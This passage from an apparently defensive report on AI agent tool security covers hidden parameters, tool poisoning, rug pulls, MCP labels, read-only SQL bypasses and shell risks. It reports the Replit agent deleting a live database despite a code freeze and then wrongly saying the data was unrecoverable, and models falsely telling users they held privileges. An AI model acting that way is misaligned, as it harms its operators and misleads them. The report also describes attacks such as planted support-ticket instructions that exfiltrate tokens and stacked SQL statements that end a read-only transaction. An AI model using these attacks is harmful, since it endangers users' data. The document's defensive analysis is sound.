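ToFu supplies the hostile values itself, whereas *HALLPERM*, a 2026 benchmark by Alam, Ahad and colleagues, tests whether models will go beyond a tool's documented parameters on their own. The researchers wrote six tools, five of which had risky hidden parameters that the server would accept but the schema did not list, such as a delete option in the file tool. Their requests needed one of the hidden options. They tested sixteen models on every combination of the six tools, four request styles and two system prompts, for a total of 768 cases.

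Models submitted a risky undocumented parameter in six cases (0.78%). Two came from Llama 3.1 8B and four from two Qwen 2.5 models, all small open models. None of the eight proprietary models did this. But in 65.95% of cases, the model's reply claimed or implied an unsafe privilege, such as running code outside its sandbox. Alam and colleagues call this combination a "safety illusion".

The larger figure measures only the text of the replies, because the schemas had no working code behind them and no tool ran. The researchers searched each reply for phrases such as "admin access" and "bypass", then had GPT-4o-mini judge the replies that matched. This method agreed closely with human labels on 100 replies. In one case, the user asked for code to run outside the sandbox. The model wrote an ordinary call with no extra parameter and told the user that the code would run outside the sandbox. A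 real server would have run it inside as usual. Misinforming the user is a problem, but the model would not have gained any access.

The test also encouraged this kind of language. The requests were for forbidden things, and the baseline prompt included the instruction to "try your best to accomplish it using the tool anyway" if the tool lacked a capability. Alam and colleagues consider this typical of production prompts, but it is close to an instruction to produce the behaviour they were measuring.

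That pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because the rate of unsafe language rose from 64.6% to 67.3% under a stricter prompt with instructions to use only documented parameters and to inform the user if these were not enough. The models may have kept making false claims, or the measure may include replies that mention a privilege only to explain that it is unavailable. The second explanation is at least part of the answer, because the rate for the code-running tool was 100% across all the models and both prompts, even though refusals were common in the experiment as a whole. The rate of unsafe language is therefore good evidence that models talk about privileges when users ask for them, but weak evidence that they would misuse tools.

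The smaller figure is also easy to misread. No model sent an undocumented parameter to the code-running tool or the database tool, but models don't need one with either tool. A model can read a file by putting the instruction in the code it submits, and the call will still fit the schema, so the schema barely restricts an executable tool. The stricter prompt reduced undocumented parameters from 0.93% to 0.60%, but with 384 cases per prompt, the difference is about one case. A server that rejects any parameter not in its schema would solve the problem more reliably.

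### Descriptions that do not match the code

The model chooses a tool without seeing its handler, so a wrong description can lead it to call a tool it would otherwise have avoided. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a weather tool. According to its description, it only looks up the weather, but its handler also saves the city in a history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have added these features for harmless reasons, such as personal recommendations, but neither the model nor the user is told about them.

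Under their definition, a tool is inconsistent if its actual function differs from the described one, or if it has effects on its surroundings that the description leaves out. They divide differences in function into four kinds:

- The code does more than the description mentions, for instance by searching cloud storage as well as local files.
- It does less.
- It does something else entirely, such as deleting a file that it was supposed to find.
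- The description is too vague to compare with the code, as in "Process local files."

The undisclosed effects include heavy use of computing resources, lasting changes to the system and transmission of sensitive data.

Shi and colleagues used a language model to compare 19,200 tool descriptions from 2,214 MCP servers with the corresponding code, and found that 9.93% were inconsistent. Because such models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, the researchers asked separately whether each description and its code were consistent and whether they were inconsistent, then had the model settle any conflict between its answers. A small fraction of servers accounted for most of the inconsistent tools.

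The most common problem was a description of features that the code did not have. This may cause a task to fail or lead a model to choose an inferior tool, but it is usually less dangerous than an undisclosed transfer of data. The 9.93% should not be read as the rate of malicious tools, because outdated documentation or a hurried developer can produce the same mismatch as deliberate deception. One proposed remedy, TRUSTDESC, generates the description automatically from the code (*Weighing the Envelope* (2026)). That requires access to the code, which a user of someone else's remote server normally lacks.

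### Tool poisoning

In a tool poisoning attack, someone writes instructions for the model into a tool's description, which the orchestrator adds to the model's input along with the tool's name and schema. *MCP-DPT* (2026) explains that the model treats these instructions as part of the tool's specification and may carry them out with other, legitimate tools. For example, a weather tool's description could include instructions to misuse the agent's email tool, even if the weather tool's handler is harmless. Those instructions could take effect even if the user never asks about the weather.

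Poisoning is therefore different from a mismatch between description and code, although an attacker can combine them. Comparing the weather tool's stated function with its handler might reveal nothing wrong. Human reviewers can also miss the problem because, according to *MCP-38* (2026), the application's interface may not show the instructions that reach the model. A declarative interface offers little protection because it restricts what the model can request from one handler, while poisoned text can influence every call the model makes.

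The security company Invariant Labs named the attack. The largest test that *Weighing the Envelope* mentions, MCPTox, used 1,348 malicious cases built around 353 real tools on 45 real servers. The 20 agent setups it tested generally failed. More capable models were often easier to exploit, plausibly because they are better at following instructions, including ones they should ignore. MCPTox is from 2025, so its results do not cover the current leading models.

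Some manipulative descriptions contain no instructions. An attacker can call a tool "most accurate" or recommend it for every task, so that the model prefers it to a safer one. This can be hard to distinguish from ordinary marketing. An attacker can also give a tool the same name as a trusted one. In MCP, tool names are expected to be unique only within each server, so two servers may both offer a tool called `search`. The specification recommends that applications distinguish them, for example by adding a server identifier to each name. It warns against using the server's self-reported name as the identifier, since two servers can share that too.

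### Tools that change after installation

Inspecting a tool before installing it does not guarantee that the tool will stay the same. In a "rug pull", the provider waits until users have approved a tool and then changes what it does or which data it can access. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for preventing this, gives the example of a wallpaper tool that later starts searching the user's documents for financial files and uploading them, while keeping the same name and version number. Applications typically did not fetch and verify a tool's full definition again before each call, so nothing prompted the user to reconsider the approval.

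MCP allows a server's list of tools to change, for example to add features. A server that supports notifications should announce the change, and the application can then fetch the new list. The specification's outline of this exchange does not include asking the user for fresh approval. Comparing the old and new definitions would reveal a changed description or schema, but not new code behind the same description. The provider of a remote server can replace the code without sending anything to the user's machine.

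*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed 19,099 servers in the official MCP registry for 89 days and found that 3.3% of their descriptions changed within 30 days. These descriptions summarize whole servers in at most 100 characters and are not the tool descriptions that a model reads, so the data cannot show how often rug pulls occur. They do show that it is hard to predict which descriptions will change. Rechecking the 5% of servers that had changed most often in the past would catch only about 20% of the description changes among servers already seen. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its text changes and regularly reviewing the whole registry. An application could follow the same rule for tool definitions.

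### Read-only and destructive labels

MCP's standard labels, such as read-only and destructive, could in principle make up for some of what a description leaves out. If the labels are missing, the application should assume by default that the tool can make destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside systems. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) says that many servers omit the labels and that applications vary in how strictly they follow these defaults.

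Applications most often use the labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. An application might run a tool labeled read-only immediately but show a warning before running one labeled destructive. This gives a dishonest provider a reason to label a destructive tool as read-only. During the original discussion of the labels, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how an application could use a label it could not trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that applications should ignore all labels from untrusted servers.

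The compromise was to make every label only a hint. The current Model Context Protocol specification, dated 28 July 2026, requires applications to treat the labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The documentation for one of the official software kits, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, goes further and advises against ever basing decisions about using a tool on labels from an untrusted server.

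These rules depend on someone deciding which servers deserve trust. Most applications treat installation as a sign of trust, so a server becomes trusted when the user knows least about it. The previous version of the specification was more cautious, describing tools in general as "arbitrary code execution" (Model Context Protocol (2025)). From the user's side, this applies to declarative tools too, because a declarative interface stops the model from choosing what code runs but leaves that choice to the server's author.

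The labels are more useful to a company that runs its own servers and controls who can change them. It can let tools labeled read-only run without confirmation, or block tools that reach the outside world once an agent has handled private data. A label does not enforce anything, so the project's maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox when a guarantee is needed. As of March, five proposals for new labels were open, including one by GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitive data. Even an accurate label describes only one tool. An email search tool may be correctly labeled read-only, but the messages it returns can contain a stranger's instructions, and the danger then depends on what else the agent can do.

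## Database queries

A manager at the invented shop wants to know how many of October's orders have not arrived. An agent with the `run_sql` tool can write the query, so the manager doesn't need someone who knows SQL.

The model first needs to know how the database is laid out, so servers for this purpose usually include tools that list the tables and their columns. The model finds a table called `orders`, with one column for the date of purchase and another for the date of delivery, and writes:

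```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM orders
WHERE placed >= '2026-10-01' AND placed < '2026-11-01'
  AND delivered IS NULL;
```

The handler logs in to the database and sends the query unchanged. The database parses it, checks that the account may read the table, counts the matching rows and returns a number, say 37. The model then tells the manager that 37 October orders are still on their way.

That answer can be wrong even if every component works. If the table also contains cancelled orders, which never get a delivery date, the query counts them too. The manager would have to see and understand the query to notice the error.

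An attacker can target this process through the question or through the data. If the shop puts the agent on its public website, anyone can type a question. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) discusses a chatbot whose database account could reach every table and run any type of statement, which gave every visitor the same power. Because the model writes the SQL, a visitor can make a request in plain English, and a filter that looks for SQL in messages will miss it. An attacker can also plant an instruction in the data, for instance in a delivery note.

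Academic research on the problem dates to at least August 2023, when *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023) examined web applications built with LangChain, a popular framework for connecting language models to other software. The researchers found these applications highly susceptible to what they called prompt-to-SQL injection. They also proposed four defences and tested them in a realistic application.

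### What parameterised queries prevent

Ordinary SQL injection requires a query that a programmer has already written, with a gap for a value. The shop's safe tool, `get_order_status`, has one:

```sql
SELECT status FROM orders
WHERE order_number = $1 AND customer_id = $2;
```

This query is parameterised: its numbered placeholders stand for values that the handler supplies separately. The database determines the query's structure without using those values, so a malformed order number matches no order. If the handler pasted the number into the query text instead, the database would have no way to separate it from the part the programmer wrote.

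MCP servers are also vulnerable to SQL injection. One server for the MySQL database system let an application read a table by requesting an address that contained the table's name. VulDB's *designcomputer mysql_mcp_server 0.2.2 SQL Injection* explains that the handler inserted this name into a fixed query without checking it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-11529* (2026) lists version 0.3.0 as the fix. The internet company Akamai found that a server for the Apache Doris database similarly added an unchecked database name to its query. Placeholders cannot fix these two queries, because a placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or database. Instead, the handler can check the name against a list of those the caller may use.

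`run_sql` has no fixed query for the data to escape from. Even if the model used placeholders correctly, its query could still delete every order. Parameterisation protects the programmer's choice of operation, but the programmer of `run_sql` left that choice to the model. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) points out that in a conventional application, running arbitrary SQL based on a user's input would itself count as SQL injection. It adds that agents often need such open-ended tools, and that the usual remedy conflicts with this need. If the shop offered only predefined queries, the manager would get an answer about October only if a programmer had anticipated the question.

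### Three places to enforce "read-only"

Developers who want an agent to write its own queries often try to limit it to reading. They can do this in three places:

- **The query text.** The handler inspects the query and refuses anything that looks like a change.
- **The transaction mode.** A transaction is a group of database operations that succeed or fail together. The handler can open a read-only one, in which the database refuses to change its tables.
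- **The account's rights.** An administrator gives the handler's account permission to read certain data and no permission to change anything.

The table below shows how these methods differ in what they stop. The text check accepts any query that begins with SELECT, the SQL keyword for reading. The handler logs in as the database's administrator for both the text check and the transaction mode. The limited account can read only order numbers and statuses.

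| What the query does | Text check | Read-only transaction | Limited account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts orders by status | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Deletes every order | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Reads, then deletes, in a single text | Runs if the connection accepts several statements | Refused, unless the text can end the transaction | Refused |
| Lists every customer's address | Runs | Runs | Refused |
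| Reads a file on the database's computer | Runs | Runs | Refused |
| Does enough work to stall the database | Runs | Runs | May run |

Even the limited account needs a separate defence against heavy queries, such as a time limit. An account that cannot write may also be able to change data by calling a stored function, because these functions can run with their owner's rights instead of the caller's. An administrator therefore has to review the functions an account can call as well as the tables it can read.

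### Checks on the query text

The MCP server `mcp-database-server` checked only whether a query began with SELECT. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-59333 Detail* (2025) records that versions up to 1.1.0 of the server's package on npm, the main public JavaScript registry, failed to enforce read-only mode, and it lists no fixed version. *CVE-2025-59333* in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, identifies two problems. The connection accepted several statements in a single query string, so only the first had to be a read. A genuine SELECT can also call functions stored in the database, some of which can overload it. Akamai found that a server for another database, Apache Pinot, relied on the same check.

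ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and their databases, had a tool called `run_sql_readonly` that checked SQL text by its first word and against a list of forbidden terms. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-48774* (2026), versions 3.0.0 to 3.0.8 applied both checks to the text as a whole rather than to each statement, then sent it over a connection that accepted several statements. A permitted read could therefore be followed by a statement that changed the database. ProxySQL's developers could have wrongly given this tool MCP's read-only label in good faith.

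Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes a Postgres server under the name AWS Labs. Its bulletin of 4 September, *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), reports that the server's list of forbidden inputs was incomplete and that an attacker could use the gap to modify data.

AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), a second bulletin published five days later, describes a statement that passed the server's read-only check and could run operating-system commands on the database's host computer. An attacker could exploit this without a login by placing text in content that the server would process while an authorised user was working with it, as in an indirect prompt injection. The attack worked only if the organisation ran its own PostgreSQL server and had given the agent's account either full administrative rights or the right to start programs. With a more limited account, the read-only check would still have passed the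 statement, but the database would have refused the command.

AWS fixed both flaws in version 1.1.7, released on 25 June according to HOL's *CVE-2026-85787*, so users who updated promptly had the fix about ten weeks before the bulletins appeared. Besides upgrading, AWS recommends using a database account with only the rights the agent needs, which it calls the strongest control.

The AWS Labs server for MySQL had a similar flaw, in which comments inside a query could hide a forbidden statement from the check. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) announces a fix in version 1.0.23 but describes the read-only mode as "a best-effort safeguard" and the MySQL account's permissions as the effective boundary. This division of responsibility is sensible if customers know about it, but someone who turns on a setting called "read-only" could easily expect more protection.

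Postgres MCP Pro, an open-source server from Crystal DBA, had a more careful design. Its restricted mode parsed each query, allowed only functions on an approved list, and ran the query in a read-only transaction. Callahan (2026), in *Postgres MCP Pro Restricted-Mode Bypass Exposes the Gap in AI Database Security*, explains that the server checked function names in some parts of a query but not in another. An attacker could therefore call a function that reads files on the database's computer, including any that contain passwords or encryption keys.

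The read-only transaction was on throughout and worked, but it could not prevent the attack because reading a file changes nothing in the database. An account without permission to read the computer's files would have prevented it. The flaw has a severity score of 9.2 out of 10. George Chen reported it on 6 June 2026, and in early September a proposed fix was still waiting for review. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026), which draws on indexes from 3 December, lists neither a fixed version nor any known attack.

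In all these checks, the handler tries to predict what the database will do with a query. The database has a complete parser for its own dialect of SQL, while the handler usually has a rough approximation, and an attacker needs only one query that the two interpret differently. Parsing the query properly removes many of the differences, but Crystal DBA's developers did that and still missed one place where a function can appear.

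### Read-only transactions that a query could end

Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL was one of the ready-made connections released with MCP. Its handler opened a read-only transaction, ran whatever text the model had written without inspecting it, and then rolled the transaction back so that nothing could be saved.

Datadog Security Labs found that the connection accepted several SQL statements in a single query string. A query string could therefore end the read-only transaction and then change or delete data with the full privileges of the server's account. PostgreSQL enforced read-only mode correctly during the transaction, but the handler allowed the model's text to end that transaction.

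The corrected handler sends the query as a prepared statement. PostgreSQL accepts only one statement in this form, so a query can no longer contain a second one. Programmers normally use prepared statements to keep values separate from the query, but here the list of values is empty and the model still writes the entire query, so the repair does not restrict what the statement can read.

The corrected handler also closes the database connection after every call. The original kept connections open and shared them between calls, so a setting changed by one caller could affect the next caller. Datadog Security Labs showed that one caller could set the query time limit so low that other people's queries failed. Restricting the database account does not prevent this, because even a read-only account can change the time limit for its own session.

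A researcher reported the flaw on 27 November 2024, two days after Anthropic announced MCP. Datadog's engineers found it independently and sent Anthropic a report and a patch on 1 April 2025. Zed Industries, which maintained its own version of the server, received the patch on 9 April and released a corrected package that day. Anthropic corrected its source code on 29 May, six months after the first report, and archived the server along with others it considered unready for production.

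When Datadog published its findings on 21 August 2025, Anthropic had still not released the corrected code as a package. Anthropic had marked the server as deprecated by 10 July, but the flawed version on npm was still getting 21,000 downloads a week, and a packaged copy on Docker Hub was getting another 1,000. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the server probably had far fewer users. But anyone who followed an old tutorial would still have installed a server whose read-only mode did not work.

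pgAdmin, a common tool for administering PostgreSQL, has had a similar problem. Its AI Assistant was meant to run queries in read-only transactions. In versions before 9.16, attackers might have been able to make it write to the database, according to the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions (2026).

### Hildebrand's tests of 19 servers

One researcher's tests suggest that such vulnerabilities are common. In *How to Hack "Read-Only" SQL MCP Servers Online (Fast)*, a conference talk published on 24 September, Hildebrand (2026) reported examining 19 SQL servers advertised as read-only and finding vulnerabilities in 18, spending no more than 30 minutes on each. Hildebrand warned that a customer-service chatbot connected to such a server might let someone change product prices or users' passwords.

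An earlier count was lower. In August, *MCP Servers for SQL* (Vivek, 2026) reported that Hildebrand had found ways around read-only mode in 14 servers, in tests published in July. Vivek does not say how many servers were tested, so the July figure does not give a rate. Hildebrand may have tested more servers over the summer, or may have held back some results until developers could fix them. Neither Hildebrand nor Vivek has explained the difference. Vivek's article is a second-hand source, written by the founder of a company that sells a hosted alternative, and it misdates Datadog's study by eight months.

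The article is still useful for its description of what went wrong. Some servers had incomplete lists of forbidden statements. Others accepted several statements at once, or failed to detect a change nested inside what looked like a read. A third group pasted the tool's arguments into a query, which is an ordinary SQL injection flaw. On PostgreSQL, at least one combination of flaws let Hildebrand run code on the database's computer. The affected servers included the official one for MariaDB, so the problem was not confined to hobby projects.

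Hildebrand's summary of the talk gives no criteria for choosing the 19 servers. If Hildebrand picked ones that looked weak, the rate of 18 out of 19 would overstate the problem, and the sample is too small for a precise estimate anyway. The time limit is more informative. If one person can find a flaw in half an hour, the developers could have found it too, and an attacker using an AI model would probably find it faster.

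### The Supabase demonstration

An agent can expose a database even if nobody bypasses a check. General Analysis, a company that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, showed this in the summer of 2025 with the MCP server of Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) described the following attack in July. A company stores its customers' support tickets in a Supabase database, alongside a private table of access tokens for other services. An attacker posing as a customer files a ticket containing instructions for an AI assistant. When one of the company's developers asks the assistant in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest tickets, it reads the instructions, queries the private table and adds the contents to the ticket as a new message, where the attacker can read them.

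The database had row-level security, which limits the rows each user can reach, but the assistant used a special account that was exempt from those limits. The attacker supplied only the text of a support ticket. The developer was entitled to use the account, and the database ran valid queries, much as Tymshare's operating system had let the compiler write to the billing file.

The demonstration was staged and used no real customer data. Supabase did not dispute that it worked. Its *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, published on 16 September 2025, gave much the same account of how planted text could lead an agent to copy private data to a place the attacker could see.

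In the documentation for its MCP server, Supabase recommends a read-only mode, which developers have to turn on. Queries then run under a PostgreSQL account that cannot write, so the restriction does not depend on checking the query text. The mode also disables at least eleven other tools, including those that create or pause projects.

Read-only mode would have blocked the last step of the demonstration, in which the assistant added a message to the ticket, but not necessarily the query that fetched the tokens. If the account can still read the private table, the tokens enter the model's input, and another tool that sends email or opens web addresses could send them to an attacker. The assistant did not need access to the tokens to read the tickets, and an account without that access would have prevented the leak whatever other tools the agent had.

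### The Replit deletion

An agent can also damage a database without an attacker's involvement. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to make no further changes without permission. Lemkin reported on X that the agent then deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

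Lemkin also posted the agent's explanations, including an admission that it had ignored the freeze. News coverage emphasised these, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is itself generated text and may not describe what caused the action. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it by rolling the database back to an earlier state.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on X and called it unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, make it easier to restore a project from a backup, and add a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss changes without making any.

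The code freeze existed only as text in the model's input. The agent's tools could still reach the live database, and no software between the model and the data enforced the freeze. A read-only database account would have done so.

Separate databases suit an agent that is building an application, which can work with test data and leave the real records alone. The shop manager's question is about real orders, so the agent answering it has to query the live database, or at least an up-to-date copy, but it never needs permission to delete an order.

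## Shell commands and generated code

An agent that writes its own SQL still has to go through the database, which can refuse a query. A shell, which is a program that reads typed commands and starts other programs, gives the agent access to almost anything installed on the computer. The agent's shell tool may need only one parameter, the command, which the handler passes to the shell as the model wrote it.

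Suppose the invented shop's courier supplies a text file about each parcel. This command counts the files that contain the word "lost":

```sh
grep -l "lost" parcels/*.txt | wc -l
```

The program `grep` lists the matching files, and the vertical bar feeds that list to `wc`, which counts its lines. Both are general-purpose programs, not written specifically for agents or parcels. The shell could also send the files to a stranger, install new software or delete the folder, if the account running it has permission.

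A code interpreter is a tool whose argument is a whole program, often in Python or JavaScript. An unrestricted interpreter is about as general as a shell, because a shell can start Python and a Python program can run shell commands. Removing one therefore does little to limit an agent that still has the other.

### One script in place of many calls

The shop's manager now asks which of the 37 undelivered orders the courier has lost. With declarative tools, the model calls one tool to list the orders and another 37 times to look up the parcels. Every result goes into the model's input, and the model has to pick out the lost parcels by reading. With an interpreter, it can write a script:

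```python
lost = []
for order in list_undelivered(month="2026-10"):
    parcel = get_parcel_status(order["tracking_number"])
    if parcel["status"] == "lost":
        lost.append(order["number"])
print(lost)
```

The script performs the same 38 operations, but the orchestrator receives a single tool call and the model gets only the final list. The model also never has to copy a tracking number between calls.

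Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, proposed CodeAct, in which an agent acts by writing Python code, and gave several reasons to expect it to work. Models see far more ordinary code in training than examples of special tool-calling formats. Programming languages already have loops, conditions and variables for storing results. The agent can import existing packages, so nobody has to build a tool for each job, and the interpreter's error messages help the model correct its mistakes.

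Some programmers prefer the command line to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In *Code execution with MCP*, Willison (2025) wrote that he no longer used MCP with coding agents because he found command-line programs and software libraries more effective for the same goals.

### Whether code improves accuracy

The often-repeated claim that code raises success rates by up to 20% comes from the CodeAct paper. Wang and colleagues wrote 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, and gave 17 models up to ten turns per task. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with calls in a fixed text format and 52.4% with calls in JSON, the format used in the weather example. It also needed about two fewer turns on average with code. Code was best or tied for best for 12 of the 17 models. None of the eight open models solved more than 16% of the tasks in any format,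 so the evidence for the claim comes mostly from the proprietary models.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, published in August by a team at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, repeated the comparison with newer models. The researchers took 309 tasks from BFCL v4, an established tool-calling benchmark, and tested 14 Anthropic and OpenAI models released between November 2024 and July 2026. Each model attempted the tasks once with JSON calls and once by writing a Python script that called the same tools. Three smaller tests covered chains of dependent calls, large batches of independent calls, and inputs flooded with irrelevant tool definitions. The accuracy figures below are averages over the 14 models:

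| Test | Tasks | JSON calls | Code | Models better / equal / worse with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main benchmark | 309 | 78.6% | 77.0% | 10 / 1 / 3 |
| Chains of 2 to 20 calls | 52 | 87.9% | 85.3% | 6 / 1 / 7 |
| Batches of 7 to 48 calls | 32 | 96.0% | 98.2% | 3 / 10 / 1 |
| Flooded with 128 definitions | 31 | 81.3% | 78.1% | 4 / 2 / 8 |

Most models did at least as well with code as with JSON on the main benchmark. The average was lower with code because three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, scored 20 to 27 percentage points lower with it. They wrote the symbol for a line break where they needed an actual line break, so their scripts failed to run. The other eleven models averaged 82.3% with code and 78.0% with JSON. Two versions of GPT-5.6 gained the most from code, at 10.6 points each. Newer models generally handled code well, so today's leading models probably do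 too.

Code's advantage grew with the length of the chain, from none on short chains to 18.8 points on chains of at least 12 calls. But only 10 of the 52 tasks had 13 calls or more, and the tools were stand-ins that returned their own arguments. In one task, the model had to find the circumference of a circle and use it as the side of a square. The tool did not calculate the circumference, so the model's script did. A script for the shop's manager could not calculate a parcel's status. It would have to get the status from the courier's reply, and the benchmark did not test whether models can write scripts that handle real replies correctly.

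The flooding result is also weaker than it appears. When the researchers added irrelevant definitions, accuracy rose by 5.5 points with code and fell by 2.3 with JSON. But code had started 11 points behind, and JSON was still ahead for eight of the 14 models afterwards. The three models with the line-break problem accounted for nearly all of code's gain, and the other eleven improved by less than a point on average.

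Code did worst on the benchmark's curated tasks with several independent calls, where it averaged 71.4% against 85.5% for JSON. The researchers attribute much of this gap to the same line-break errors. Code had a clear advantage in very large batches for at least one model, Claude Sonnet 5. It made every required JSON call in batches of up to 70 but failed completely at 100, while its scripts made all 100 calls. GPT-5.6-Sol handled 100 calls in either format.

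Speed is a better reason to use code than accuracy is. Thirteen of the 14 models finished the chained tasks sooner with code, often in about half the time. Code used 1.5 times as many input tokens on those tasks, but in the batch test it was cheaper than JSON above about 26 calls.

### Calling MCP tools from code

An agent can also write code that calls declarative tools, as in DADL's Code Mode. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, introduced a technique of the same name in September 2025. In *Code Mode*, Varda and Pai converted MCP tools into functions in TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, and asked a model to write programs that called them. They found that agents could handle more tools, and more complex ones, this way.

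Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* followed in November 2025. In its main example, a user asks an agent to fetch a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a customer's record in Salesforce. With ordinary tool calls, the model reads the transcript as a result and writes it again as an argument, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. A script can pass the transcript directly between the services. Anthropic also suggests presenting tools as files in folders, so that the agent opens only the definitions it needs. In the example, this reduces token use from 150,000 to 2,000.

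The folder design may reduce accuracy. As a baseline, *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* tested a similar setup in which models had to find tool definitions in a file system. With this setup, average accuracy dropped by 32 points when the researchers added irrelevant tools. Anthropic's post reports token savings but does not measure accuracy.

Keeping data out of the model's input helps protect privacy. Anthropic describes how a script could copy customers' contact details into Salesforce without the model receiving them. Keeping data out should also reduce prompt injection, because an instruction hidden in a transcript cannot influence a model that never receives the transcript. This protection is lost if the user wants a summary of the transcript, because the model then has to read it.

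Both companies say that generated code needs isolation. Anthropic calls for "appropriate sandboxing, resource limits, and monitoring", and acknowledges that direct tool calls avoid this overhead and the security questions it raises. Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026) says the company runs the code in an isolated environment and keeps login credentials out of the model's input. Cloudflare turned code mode on by default for all its portals, which connect agents to several MCP servers at once, but its developer documentation recommends direct calls for simple tasks with a small, fixed set of tools.

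Isolation protects the computer and the credentials, but the script can still call the connected tools with the user's rights. Carey, in *Code Mode*, announced an MCP server for Cloudflare's entire API. Tomé and Curry, in *Code Mode*, report that the API has more than 2,500 endpoints, available through two tools whose definitions take about 1,000 tokens. An injected instruction could lead an agent with this server to write a script that uses any endpoint the user's login allows. The script could make hundreds of changes before the model, or a person watching it, saw the first result.

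### Running commands by mistake

An interpreter is supposed to run the model's code. Other tools end up running commands because of a flaw called command injection, in which input meant as data becomes part of an operating-system command. The cause is usually a handler that builds the command by joining pieces of text. Here are two ways to write a tool that shows the history of one branch of a software project, using the version-control program Git:

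```python
# A shell parses the whole line, including the argument
subprocess.run(f"git log {branch}", shell=True)

# Git starts directly and receives the branch name as one argument
subprocess.run(["git", "log", branch])
```

Both handlers can have the same schema, with a single string for the branch. The first inserts that string into a command and passes the command to a shell, so a value containing characters special to the shell can change what runs.

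The second handler uses no shell and keeps the argument separate from the command, much as a parameterised query keeps a value separate from the SQL. It still needs to check the value, because Git might interpret an unexpected string as an option instead of a branch name.

A developer can fix command injection in a tool that shows a branch's history without removing any of the tool's functionality. No equivalent fix exists for a code interpreter, because its purpose is to run code, so its operator has to decide who may use it and which files, networks and credentials the code can reach.

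### Lists of forbidden commands

Many developers try to make an executable tool safer by blocking a list of commands. A developer who doesn't want an agent to delete files might block the usual delete command, but other programs can also delete files or overwrite their contents. A script can call its language's own functions for deleting files, or assemble the name of a blocked command while it runs, so that the name never appears in the text. These are ordinary features of shells and programming languages, and the developer has to anticipate all of them, including those in software installed later.

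The text checks on database queries failed in a similar way, even though SQL is a much smaller language than Python. A better scanner would catch more, but work going back to Alan Turing in 1936 shows that no program can correctly predict the behaviour of every other program from its code. A scanner must therefore let some harmful programs through or refuse some harmless ones.

Langflow, an open-source program for building AI agents, has had this problem repeatedly. Its users connect components into workflows called flows, and can write their own components in Python. IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, described one case in a July bulletin (IBM, 2026). A check meant to stop public flows from running code relied on a list of forbidden components, but the list omitted several that run code written by an agent. An attacker could exploit the omission without an account.

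With a list of permitted components, an omission would have the opposite effect. Langflow would refuse to run the missing component, and a user would report the problem.

The following month, IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in component generation* reported weaknesses in how Langflow scanned and validated Python, including components generated by its AI assistant. Users with an account could bypass these checks and run code with the permissions of the Langflow process.

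### The record of MCP vulnerabilities

In November, He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, published a dataset of known flaws in MCP software. They searched the CVE catalogue for records from January 2025 to February 2026 that mentioned "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol", and found 119. Removing duplicates and invalid records left 108. Of these, 72 used the abbreviation for something else, such as a type of chip packaging. The researchers also removed eight records that mentioned the protocol only in passing and four with incomplete or unconfirmed information. That left 24, which their list of records sorts as follows:

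| Kind of flaw | Servers | Clients | Software kits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Path traversal | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Other remote code execution | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Web page reaches a local server (DNS rebinding) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Unauthorised access | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Others, one of each | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | 11 | 8 | 5 | 24 |

Only three of the 11 injection and code execution flaws that He and colleagues list were in servers, although they describe both groups as mainly a server problem. The other eight were in software kits and clients, which here means applications that connect to MCP servers, along with tools for developing them. A company that carefully vets its servers could therefore still be exposed through the application on an employee's laptop.

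In 18 of the 24 cases, the researchers blamed insufficient checking of input. Their case studies describe fixes that security engineers have known for years:

- **Command injection.** Anthropic's own MCP server for Git passed arguments into commands without adequate checks. Anthropic began cleaning the arguments in a version released in December 2025.
- **Path traversal.** The same server did not properly confine requests to the permitted project folder. The fix compares each path with that folder before doing anything else.
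- **Code generation.** Orval, which writes programs from OpenAPI descriptions, copied text from a description into the program without making it safe. A malicious description could therefore add code of its own. Orval's developers now escape the text, so that it stays text.
- **Unauthorised access.** Dive, a desktop application, let a web link install a new MCP server with too little confirmation from the user. Its developers strengthened the confirmation step.

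He et al. did not test these fixes and relied on the developers' accounts of them. They also recommend replacing shell commands with library functions that take structured arguments, and disabling dangerous tools that nobody uses.

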